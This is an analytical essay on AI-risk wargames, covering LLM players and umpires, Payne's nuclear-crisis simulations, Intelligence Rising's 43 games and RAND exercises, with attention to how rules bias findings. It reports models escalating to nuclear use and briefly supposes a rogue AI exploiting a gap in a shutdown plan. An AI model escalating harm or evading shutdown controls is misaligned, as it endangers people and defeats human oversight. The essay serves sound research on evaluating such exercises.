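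Organisers should also run the exercise with different AI goals and report the results separately for each, because a single figure for how often humanity loses would mostly reflect how often the dice make the AI misaligned. Suppose humans lose 80% of runs with a misaligned AI and 10% of runs with an aligned one. If the dice make the AI misaligned a third of the time, humans lose 33% of all runs. If the dice do so two-thirds of the time, humans lose 57%, even if everyone plays the same way.

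The choice of players also matters. The AI Futures Project lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists among its past participants. They know the subject, but people who spend an afternoon on this exercise are probably more worried about AI than most officials. Mowshowitz wanted more national security specialists to play because he had heard that the one session with such people was rather hopeful in key ways.

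Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Kwa played under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they learn but not reveal who was there, so he doesn't say which role he had or who played the AI. Readers can't tell whether an expert or a beginner lost to the pause, or whether the same people played in both runs. There is still a good reason to keep the rule, because it encourages officials and lab staff to speak freely.

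Other groups can repeat the exercise, however. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* reports that the group ran the AI 2027 exercise once unchanged before adapting it to questions about animal welfare. The organisers could also publish, without naming anyone, the AI's goals, its abilities in each round and every ruling on its moves. An engineer who wasn't there could then identify the rulings that decided the game and say which were wrong.

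## Language models as players

Exercises with human players are hard to repeat because each one needs a dozen suitable people in a room. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play the roles instead. War on the Rocks estimates that hundreds of runs take hours with models, while dozens take months with people. Organisers can also set each player's background in the prompt (the written instructions a model receives), change one condition and run the exercise again. Models are always available to play an opponent, whereas specialists who can play a foreign government are scarce and bring their own biases.

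### How an automated exercise works

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe an early and fairly simple system called Snow Globe. It has a program called the control, which acts as the umpire, and any number of players. A run goes like this:

1. The user writes a scenario, or has the model write one, and gives each player a persona such as "lawyer" or "data scientist".
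2. The control sends the model each player's persona, the history of the game so far and a question about what the player does next.
3. The model answers for each player. In a team, each member answers separately and a leader combines the answers.
4. The control has the model turn all the plans into a story of what happens over the next month.
5. The control adds the story to the history and starts the next turn.

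Hogan and Brennen add "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt in step 4 to generate events that no player planned. They found this worked surprisingly well. When the umpiring went wrong, the model usually repeated earlier text or invented plans the players had not made. A person can also play any role, including umpire.

Hogan and Brennen used Snow Globe to play HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents. A single artificial player stood in for the whole group, and a game took less than a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small group of people. But Schelling's main reason for holding a game was that players can misread each other, which can't happen with only one player. Snow Globe can give each side different information and even a different model. If one model plays both governments and the umpire, though, all three will probably interpret a signal in much the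 same way.

Newer systems require more input from players before each move and keep fuller records. In an engine built by the Long Game Project in Melbourne, each player states an action, the arguments for and against it, and its odds of success. The umpire turns these into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides the result. The engine logs every ruling and the reasons for it.

### Models as umpires

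In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) used that engine to test how much a model's rulings vary. He took 378 actions from nine games about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players followed a script and the die rolls stayed the same, so only the umpire could change an outcome.

Rerunning the same model as umpire changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes when it could only adjust a number from a rulebook, and 14 to 16% when it set the number freely. Swapping one company's model for another's added about three percentage points, but nine games are too few to confirm a difference that small.

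These rates can easily change a conclusion. One of the exercise's published findings depends on 15 rulings. If each has a 15% chance of changing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.85¹⁵, or 91%. At 5% per ruling, the chance is still 54%. In Epstein's test, every rerun changed how often this finding appeared.

A panel of four models didn't solve the problem. It reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, 24 in one direction and 16 in the other, so the number of successes changed by only eight. Reporting only the success rate would have hidden most of these changes. Disagreement within the panel also didn't predict which rulings were unstable. Epstein works for the Long Game Project and his paper has not yet been peer reviewed, but he makes clear that he measured how stable the rulings were, not whether they were right.

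### Payne's nuclear crises

In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw a description of each option but not the numbers Payne had assigned to the options, which ranged from −95 to 1,000.

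Press accounts disagree about how often the models used nuclear weapons, partly because there are two ways to count. One is the share of the 21 games in which at least one side reached a given level. The other is the share of the 42 players (14 for each model) that did. The last column below combines Payne's rates for the three models.

| Level reached | Games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | All players |
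| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% | 43% |

The 95% figure correctly describes two results, each of which happened in 20 of the 21 games. In the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), it is the share of games in which both sides signalled. The same page quotes Payne using it for tactical nuclear use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* defines the second result most clearly, as at least one model using a tactical weapon.

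Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* instead reports tactical nuclear use in about 75% of games and strategic nuclear threats in about half. These figures are close to the shares of players that took each step, so the reporter may have averaged the rates for the three models. The article also says that no model voluntarily started an all-out nuclear war, but Gemini did so once.

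Payne's category for tactical use covers every option valued at 450 or more, including two threats, at 850 and 950, so a game could count as tactical use even if nobody fired a weapon. His rules also gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident raised a lower choice. Payne counts those accidents in the model's rate of all-out war, so some of the tactical use may be accidental too.

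Nuclear escalation also rarely made opponents back down in the study. They did so after 25% of all nuclear-level actions and 18% of actions at the tactical level or above. A separate count in the appendix gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14%. Payne (2026) applies the 25% figure to tactical use in his own summary, *Shall we play a game?*, but the paper's figures for tactical use are lower.

### What the rules rewarded

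Payne's scoring favoured escalation. After each turn, the side with the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities gained little territory until one side had crossed the tactical threshold, which gave players who wanted to use such threats a reason to cross it. In one scenario, players read in their briefing that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

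None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules make this less puzzling, because a concession tended to give up territory, and a player could win only by holding more territory or by making the other side surrender. The game didn't show the models the numbers behind the options, but it did show them how the balance shifted after every turn.

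However, the rules don't explain everything. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about the loyalty of allies, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling, although one was slowly losing ground. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached a strategic threat within 16 turns.

GPT-5.2 also escalated more often under a deadline. It reached the tactical level in all eight of its games with a deadline and in one of the six without. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. The scenarios with deadlines included a feared first strike and a threatened overthrow of the government, which could have led to more escalation even without a deadline.

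### The dispute over why models escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, while much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. Public text used to train models therefore contains their threats but few of their doubts.

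Another team, writing in War on the Rocks, suspects instead that the game's objectives lead models to escalate. It put models in charge of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. At first, the players set their own agendas, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The team then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the team told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

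The team warns that a few runs of each version aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Its games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, and nobody knows which difference mattered. The first two versions gave players no goals, and all three let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The training text stays the same when an organiser adds an objective or a deadline, so it can't by itself explain why the same model then behaves differently. The objective, for its part, can't explain why different models behave differently in the same scenario. Later training may also matter. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 held back because its developer had rewarded answers that people rated as helpful and harmless. (Panda and Reddie describe this as a hypothesis about why models escalate, but Payne uses it to explain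 restraint.)

An organiser could test much of this cheaply by running four versions of one crisis, giving the model an explicit objective, a menu of moves, both or neither. Testing the effect of training text is harder because outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they could add writing about how wars end to the prompt and see whether the model's moves change.

### Comparisons with human players

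The first detailed comparison of language models with experts used models that are now old. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a two-move crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They then had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up.

Lamparth and colleagues compared how often the experts and the language models chose each of 21 actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no closer to the humans. By a rough calculation, a comparison of 48 human teams with 80 simulated ones can reliably detect only gaps of about 25 percentage points or more when about half the teams choose an action.

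Some of the differences matter for anyone looking for overlooked factors. When the models simulated a discussion within a team, they produced what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", with little real disagreement. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

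Hogan and Brennen did find that personas mattered. They ran a crisis between two invented countries 20 times for each of three pairings of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were doves, four times when one was a hawk and 14 times when both were. But the personas were really objectives, because the hawks had instructions to pursue a national goal even if it meant starting a war, and the doves had instructions to avoid war at all costs. The result shows that the model followed instructions, which is more consistent with the War on the Rocks runs than with the idea that a model can imitate different personalities.

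### A model as Russia

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute tested a model directly against people. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the exercise. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced Russia, played by an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT that was already old. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

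When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded by sending armed coast guard vessels, protesting at the United Nations, banning exports of Arctic crude oil and releasing staged footage of the boarding. This divided the attachés between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the argument in public. They recognised the mixture of ambiguity and deniable pressure as typically Russian.

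The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia also found clear faults:

- The model was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate risk, and it rarely explained its choices.
- Its Russia worked too smoothly, with no corruption, supply problems or bad information passed up to the leadership.
- It made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas that Russia doesn't sell to Poland.
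- It cited a maritime safety convention as the basis for a closed zone, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones.

Wolfe attributes the model's caution partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation. The model stayed below open conflict, whereas Payne's models, playing under rules that rewarded escalation, used nuclear weapons. The models and scenarios were different, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests treating the level of violence in such a game as a result of its design until someone has rerun it with different incentives.

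The exercise had no human team playing Russia for comparison. Its reviewers judged whether the model's behaviour was plausible, which mostly means whether it matched what they already expected of Russia. A stricter test would give specialists written moves from both a model and a human team without saying which was which. It would also include crises that real governments later faced.

### Are models any good at finding missing factors?

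A large number of runs is a poor reason to trust a model's list of factors, because repeated runs of one model repeat its blind spots. Extra runs by one facilitator soon add little for the same reason. Using models from several companies helps, but they may share some blind spots because they were trained on much of the same public text.

Human exercises often yield useful discoveries because players know things that nobody has written down, or are wrong about their own organisation. In the homeland security game that Rubel described, state emergency managers wrongly expected federal help to arrive without a request. A model that had read the regulations would probably have filed the request, and the game would not have exposed the misunderstanding. The frictionless Russia in Wolfe's exercise suggests the same weakness in language models.

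Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by models provide evidence about models and very little about how people would handle a crisis. They think models are better used to support human games, in tasks such as checking a scenario for contradictions before play, preparing injects, suggesting how an adversary might respond, and searching the notes afterwards for moments when players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions.

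Their objection is weaker when the organisers only want ideas. If a model generates the idea that a rogue AI could exploit some gap in a shutdown plan, an engineer can check whether the gap exists, even if the rest of the game was unrealistic. The work then shifts from running games to checking results. Suppose 1,000 runs produce 500 different suggestions and 2% of them are real. At 15 minutes per suggestion, a specialist would need 125 hours to find ten missing factors, which might be worthwhile for a national crisis plan.

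Models are also well suited to testing factors that people have already suggested. An organiser can run 50 games in which cloud companies cooperate and 50 in which they refuse, with everything else the same. If the two sets end the same way, either the factor doesn't matter or the model fails to simulate its effect, so a specialist still needs to read some of the games. The models' written reasons can help the specialist, though War on the Rocks cautions that they may misstate a model's actual reasoning.

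The objection is also weaker when the model plays an AI. The War on the Rocks article argues that wargames should study whoever makes the decisions, including machines and mixed teams of people and AI. A ministry that plans to use a model as a crisis adviser can learn something by putting that model in an exercise. But the result applies to that model with that prompt, and Payne's deadline games suggest that behaviour in one scenario is a poor guide to behaviour in another. The result is also weak evidence of how a more capable successor would behave.

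### What validation would require

An article in War on the Rocks points out that detecting a model's bias requires comparing its output with something outside the model. One option is to repeat Green's test of role-play on conflicts with known outcomes, using a model in place of his students. But unlike the students, a model may well have been trained on accounts of how an old conflict ended, and disguising the names may not keep it from identifying the conflict. The test therefore needs conflicts that ended after the model was trained, or current disputes for which forecasts are recorded before the outcome is known.

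For finding factors, whether models add to a human list matters more than whether they predict the outcome. Organisers could give the same scenario to human groups and to models, have specialists check every factor without knowing its source, and compare the two lists. Suppose the humans find 20 confirmed factors and the models find 25, including ten of the humans' 20. If the lists are independent, the models have probably found about half of all the factors too, so the total would be about 50. The two lists together contain 35, so about 15 would still be missing.

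In practice, the lists are not independent, because models learn from what people write. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low, so the true number of factors missing from both lists is probably more than 15. The 15 factors that only the models found would still be a gain, but an organiser who replaced the humans with models would lose the ten that only the humans found.

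## How rules and umpires shape the results

When Epstein had language models rule again on the same moves, up to 16% of the outcomes changed. Human umpires can also be inconsistent, and their rulings can be influenced by a wish to please superiors or by their own ideas about how the story should end. Anyone crediting a result to the players therefore needs to know how the umpire reached the rulings behind it.

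### Free, rule-based and matrix adjudication

Suppose the players in charge of the US government try to nationalise a leading AI company.

In free adjudication, the umpire decides the result of each move by judgment, ruling, for example, that Congress blocks a nationalisation. This works for any move the players can invent. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article about the automated system of that name, defends open-ended games on the grounds that real life rarely follows predefined rules. But the ruling is one person's opinion, and another umpire might have let the nationalisation go ahead. The umpire may also want to create an exciting finish or avoid embarrassing an important guest. Such errors are hard to find afterwards unless somebody writes down the reasons for each ruling.

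In rule-based adjudication, the designer sets the method beforehand. A rule might compare the government's political influence with the company's and use a die roll to decide the outcome. Two umpires then reach the same answer, and anyone can check it. But the designer chooses the numbers, and a wrong one affects every run, so the error can look like a consistent finding. Players also learn what earns points, so nobody will organise a strike by the company's engineers if the rules give it no effect.

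In matrix adjudication, the umpire turns the players' arguments for and against nationalisation into odds. This uses everyone's knowledge and produces a record of reasons, but it favours people who argue well. It also fails when the whole group shares a mistaken belief, because nobody argues against it. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more numerical version, where a matrix weighs an action by the resources behind it.

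In some exercises, a "white cell" makes the rulings. It consists of one or more people who have no other job. This helps when players might distrust the facilitator, though less so if someone senior can overrule the white cell.

### The rehearsal for Midway

In early May 1942, the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway in a war game aboard the battleship *Yamato*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff of the fleet whose plan the game tested, presided. The usual account comes from a post-war book by the Japanese naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. When American land-based bombers attacked the Japanese carriers, Okumiya, who was an umpire, rolled dice and scored nine hits, which sank the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, so that only the *Kaga* sank. It then reappeared in the next part of the game, which covered later operations in the South Pacific.

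A month later, Japan lost four carriers at Midway, including both of these, and the story became a standard warning about umpires who protect the plan. Some historians doubt that the reversal mattered much. The bombers based on Midway hit no carriers, and dive bombers from the American carriers fatally damaged all four, so Ugaki's three hits were closer to the land-based bombers' actual result than the nine Okumiya rolled. Reviving the *Kaga* also had a practical purpose, like refloating the fleet in Millennium Challenge, because the staff still had other operations to rehearse.

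The source may also be unreliable. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that Fuchida's account of the battle was wrong in important places, and Okumiya was telling a story about a superior who had overruled him.

The question about an American ambush, which Rubel describes, was a better warning than the dice because it concerned the danger that destroyed the carriers. The staff ignored it, and they didn't need to reverse a ruling to do so. Still, an officer whose own staff's plan is under test should not have the final say on losses, even if his number is the better one.

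### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising, the AI game with the fullest published record, combines fixed rules with free rulings. Its designers added the rules to the original free-form role-play at a workshop in Oxford in 2019. An online version followed in 2020.

Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the game's introductory slides for players, lists about 30 minutes per turn and four to six turns per game. Elections every two turns represent a four-year cycle, so each turn covers two years.

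Each turn, the teams negotiate, and then each team chooses two policy actions without knowing the others' choices. The designers set the limit at two to make players prioritize. The actions can be almost anything, from visas for AI researchers to a naval blockade. According to the slides, at least one of the two actions must be public. Each team also assigns its AI researchers to projects, which it may keep secret. The facilitator resolves all the choices together, handles the secret ones privately, and tells the players what happened.

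Every team has four scores: hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. These scores help decide whether an action succeeds. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice, and each five or six counts as a success. If an action needs only one success, it has a 33% chance of succeeding with one die and a 70% chance with three (1 − (2/3)³).

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries make others possible. One lane covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments. Discoveries bring rewards. For example, an early language model can lead to a product that adds a point to the budget, or to automated propaganda that adds a point of soft power. Discoveries also create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can use actions to reduce. A shared score for global stability starts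 at 7 out of 10.

The fourth and highest level has two systems that would transform society. One is AGI, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a wide range of AI services without a single agent in charge. A team wins by developing either system safely, or by holding a lead of three points in one of its scores for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if a team develops either system without adequate safety measures.

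Each team that deploys a system makes a final dice roll to decide whether that system is safe, and the ending is bad if any team's roll fails. If each team has a 70% chance of success, for example, the chance that three teams all succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. So a race in which three teams finish together usually ends badly, even if each is fairly careful.

This rule rests on two assumptions. The first is that the teams fail independently. But teams that used the same safety research would tend to succeed or fail together, which would put the chance of a good ending between 34% and 70%. The second is that the safe systems can't contain an unsafe one. Either assumption might be wrong, and the players can't test them through their decisions.

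### The study of 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk. Existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, student groups and four AI companies, arranged the other 38. The types of group they list don't include governments, though three groups are classed as "other". Conference games had 20 to 60 players, and the rest usually had 8 to 12.

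In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their knowledge of the technology helps, but they had probably also read many of the same arguments about AI races.

The findings come from three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped run 20, 19 and 15 of the games respectively, some of them together. All three also helped design the game and co-wrote the study. They acknowledge that this lets them push stories in particular directions, explicitly or implicitly, and that they regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are not independent.

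After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking 11 themes, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers, by how prominent they had been. Facilitators did this for 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, the study's fourth author, who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The facilitators separately listed lessons for policymakers, recurring patterns and ways their own views had changed. They then met to group what they had listed, under Saeri's guidance.

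This procedure kept one facilitator from dominating the initial lists, but it couldn't supply details that nobody had recorded about the other 26 games. The study mostly describes frequency with phrases such as "often" and "in quite a few games". Counts from the 17 forms would have let readers check some of these descriptions.

The facilitators sorted the recurring patterns into 12 groups. In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for. They raced one another and talked to governments about safety, but often neglected it themselves until the end. American companies tended to side with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing. Cyberattacks and theft were widespread, and more than one team often reached transformative AI on the last turn. In quite a few games, whoever was behind attacked the leader. Good endings nearly always required coordination between competitors,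 and pausing before the most advanced level often helped.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) overstates the evidence when it says the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, because racing to the top of the technology tree is one of the ways to win the game. The facilitators' own views call for the same caution. They write that their concern about an AI race has grown significantly because of what they saw in the games, but what they saw depended partly on their own rules and rulings.

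### Which patterns did the players supply?

The study partly answers this by listing the relevant rules beside most of the patterns. The table below separates the two contributions for six of these patterns.

| Pattern | What the rules supplied | What the players supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies outrun governments | Companies create new concerns unless governments act early | Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared |
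| Teams hoard resources | Points help actions succeed, and a three-point lead wins | A strong preference for AI researchers and chips |
| Elections disrupt US policy | A dice roll every two turns | The new president's behaviour |
| China nationalises companies more easily | Extra obstacles for the US government | Close cooperation between the two Chinese teams |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | The leader's success can end the game | The choice of an attack over a deal |
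| Nobody delays deployment for safety | Deploying can win the game, but waiting can't | Refusal of an explicit offer to wait |

The clearest finding built into the rules is that companies move faster than governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game to produce this result unless governments acted early on regulation or foresight, and they also made AI progress faster than they themselves expected. The limit of two actions a turn adds to the effect. If new technology created five concerns a turn and each action could remove one, the two governments would fall behind even if they spent all four of their actions on removing concerns and every action succeeded.

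The finding that governments lag behind technology may still be true. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the slow regulation of cars and social media, which is real evidence for it. The 43 games add little evidence because their designers built the same belief into the rules. The games can show how players responded to the problem. Some players in government roles kept discussing misinformation and data governance while companies were already pursuing transformative AI.

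Facilitators' discretionary rulings can have the same effect as a rule. When the US team tried to nationalise a company, for example, a facilitator might require a stability check to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent the company's lawsuits. Such obstacles are reasonable to expect, but they mean readers can't treat the rarity of full American nationalisation as something the players discovered, especially as facilitators resolved these attempts differently.

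By contrast, players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns at the same table and planned together, although nobody had told them to and the facilitators had presented them as separate teams. They also tended to take AI safety seriously and to behave more predictably than the US team, and the study lists no rule that explains this. Both patterns therefore came from the players, who were mostly European and American, so the patterns are better evidence of how such people imagine China than of what the Chinese government would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

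Perhaps the most striking result is that no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered teams the chance to wait for more safety work in almost every game. Many of these players knew the arguments for caution well.

The rules made waiting unattractive. If three teams are ready to deploy and each has a 70% chance of a safe system, the chance of a good ending is 34%. If one of them waits, that chance rises to 49%, but the waiting team gives up its own chance to win. On the last turn, it also has no later opportunity to deploy. A real company might face similar incentives, but it would have to deal with employees, customers and courts afterward.

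Players also found things the designers had left out. The facilitators added rules for computing power at a participant's request. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan, which could include seizing its chip factories. Players often objected to a scenario in which a single company becomes rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the objection may reflect a realistic judgement about markets or a failure to imagine extreme cases, and they mention the East India Company as a precedent for such a company. Either way, the objection is worth following up because it challenges an assumption that designers might never have questioned.

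The games did not give every actor a team. In the early free-form games, the designers tried teams that neither developed advanced AI nor governed its developers, and found that these teams had little effect, but that conclusion also rested on the umpires' rulings. Small companies appeared only as outside shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups in fact produced the best-performing AI products.

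### Theft, deception and broken treaties

The rules encouraged model theft, deception and late treaty-breaking, though not to the same extent. These actions may therefore be weaker evidence about people than they seem, even though each requires a player to decide to behave badly.

Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games, and the rules give teams a strong incentive to steal. The slides list hacking other players as a use of cyber power, and the technology tree includes tools for it. A successful theft can close a research gap in one turn, and a lead in cyber power can win the game outright.

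The victims' behaviour is more informative. Teams often reached the last turns without having secured their systems and then lost years of research at once. They could have defended themselves and had an obvious interest in doing so. The limit on actions may partly explain this neglect, since a team that used one action on security had only one left for everything else. An AI company can check whether it has the same problem by comparing its security budget and plans with what its engineers think a determined government could do.

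Deception depended on the option to act in secret. Companies would sign a treaty in public and continue the forbidden research in private. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this is to be expected in a zero-sum game, which Intelligence Rising implicitly is. However, American companies deceived their government much more often than Chinese companies did, even though both had the same secret options. That difference probably reflects the players' beliefs about the two countries. Government players rarely prioritized auditing the companies, although audits would have been an obvious response.

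Treaty-breaking is the weakest evidence of the three. Only a few games had an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. The facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or try to defect, and indicate how easy defecting would be given the parties' verification efforts. Usually at least one party defected.

It takes only one defecting party to produce this result. If four parties each defect independently with probability 0.3, the chance of at least one defection is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With a probability of 0.5, it would be 94%. So the result is compatible with players who each comply more often than not. The facilitator's question may also have given some players the idea of defecting, and a party that defects on the last turn doesn't have to live with the consequences.

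A better measure would be the share of individual parties that defected, reported separately for strong and weak verification. A finding that parties complied much more often under strong verification would help a treaty negotiator, though the facilitator's remark about how easy it was to cheat could have caused some of the difference.

### Tsunami and other games with different rules

If theft remains common in a game that gives no points for cyber power, the points can't be the whole explanation. So a pattern that persists when the rules and umpires change has better support than one that appears only in repeated runs of the same game.

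RAND's Tsunami, published in October 2025, covers much of the same subject as Intelligence Rising but concentrates on national leaders and relations between states. In Intelligence Rising, half the teams are companies. Tsunami also covers what happens when countries deploy AGI and fit it into their societies under economic, military and cultural pressures, whereas Intelligence Rising usually ends at deployment.

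These differences make Tsunami useful for checking patterns in how states behave. If its leaders also turned to force when a competitor got ahead, the pattern would not depend on a final race in which the front-runner's success ends the game. If they held back because they had to keep governing afterwards, some of the violence in Intelligence Rising would look like an effect of the last turn. Tsunami is less useful for checking whether companies deceive their own governments.

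RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces a second game, Breakwater, for directly studying when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI progress. The game is also used to study how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks players accept. A game about preventive attacks leads players to consider them, so the number of attacks wouldn't be very informative on its own. It would be more informative if attacks became more common when players believed a rival was about to succeed. RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses from the early plays.

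Agreement between different games can also mislead. In RAND's 26 games about loss of control over AI, which used five scenarios, players always faced a future in which AGI outpaces governance. Someone who read RAND's report alongside the study of Intelligence Rising might conclude that 69 games had shown governments falling behind, when the organisers of both had assumed it. The AI Futures Project's exercise similarly assumes theft, since it starts after China has stolen an American model.

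The idea that AI companies could become as powerful as governments has somewhat better support. In Intelligence Rising, companies often grew until their research capacity and ready cash matched or exceeded the government's, helped by a technology tree that rewards research. Players in RAND's discussion-based games on economic disruption repeatedly worried about a few companies resisting oversight and capturing the political process. RAND's games had a different format and different organisers, but their scenarios were still about very powerful AI, and it is easier to express a worry about corporate power than to show how a company would acquire it.

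### How to test for a built-in finding

Before anyone designs another game, organisers can play their own, choosing every action at random from a list of typical moves. Any pattern in these runs comes from the rules or the list. The coin-tossing treaty partners above are a small example, and a computer could do the same for the whole game if the organisers wrote down how they resolve each type of move.

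The next step is to change one rule and keep the rest. The War on the Rocks team did this when it replayed its border crisis with an explicit objective for one side. For Intelligence Rising, useful changes might include these:

| Pattern | Change to the rules | What would point to the players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments react late | Give governments four actions instead of two | They still wait for problems to appear |
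| Teams steal models | Remove the win for a lead in cyber power | Theft is about as common |
| Parties break treaties | End the game at a random, unannounced time | Parties defect about as often |
| Nobody delays deployment | Continue for two turns after deployment | Teams still refuse to wait |

The Intelligence Rising team has already made one such change. In 2023 it added a "policy tree", based on research into governing advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games with this tree out of their study, which kept the remaining games comparable. In the older version, players in government roles struggled to think of inventive regulation, and the excluded games could help to show whether this was why they acted late. If players with a list of policies acted earlier, the main cause was a lack of ideas; otherwise it was something else, perhaps the limit on actions or competition with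 other countries.

To compare the two versions fairly, organisers should assign groups to them at random, because a class of students may play differently from a team at an AI company. Each facilitator should run both versions, so that differences between facilitators aren't mistaken for differences between versions. Ideally, facilitators wouldn't know which result the designers expect.

More runs also make it easier to distinguish a rule's effect from chance. Suppose theft occurs in nine of ten games under the old rules and in five of ten under the new ones. If the rule change had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 14% of the time. With 18 of 20 games against ten of 20, that probability falls to about 1.4%. The 43 games could therefore have supported one comparison with 20 games on each side, though repeated games run by the same few facilitators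 provide less evidence than the same number of independent games.

Umpires need a separate test. The organisers can give a second umpire the written record of each move, without the original ruling or the ending, and see how often the two umpires disagree. Disagreements about moves that decided the game deserve the most attention. For these, the organisers can continue the game from the disputed move under each ruling and report whether the ending changes.

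The strongest check would be to give a separate team only the question, such as whether states attack when a competitor is about to build transformative AI, and have it design its own game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call for other teams to develop and run such exercises so that everyone can compare lessons, which requires good records. ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds* proposes a centre that would digitise and centralise the US military's existing wargaming database. An archive of AI games would be just as useful if it included the rules, moves and rulings as well as the conclusions.

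A pattern that disappears when a rule changes may still be real. Suppose teams stop stealing models once the game no longer allows secret actions. Real governments can act in secret, so the original rule was more realistic and theft remains a serious possibility. The test has shown that theft in the game depended on secrecy, and the organisers can ask security specialists how much secrecy real governments and companies would have.

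## Turning crisis exercises into a list of critical factors

An umpire has almost nothing to decide in RAND's Day After AGI exercises, because the players discuss a crisis and recommend a response, and the organisers write the second half of the scenario in advance. The difficult step is turning two hours of conversation into a list of the factors that mattered.

### From invitation to report

By October 2025, RAND had completed 52 runs using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. He puts the total at more than 1,400 player hours, which comes to 13 or 14 people per two-hour run.

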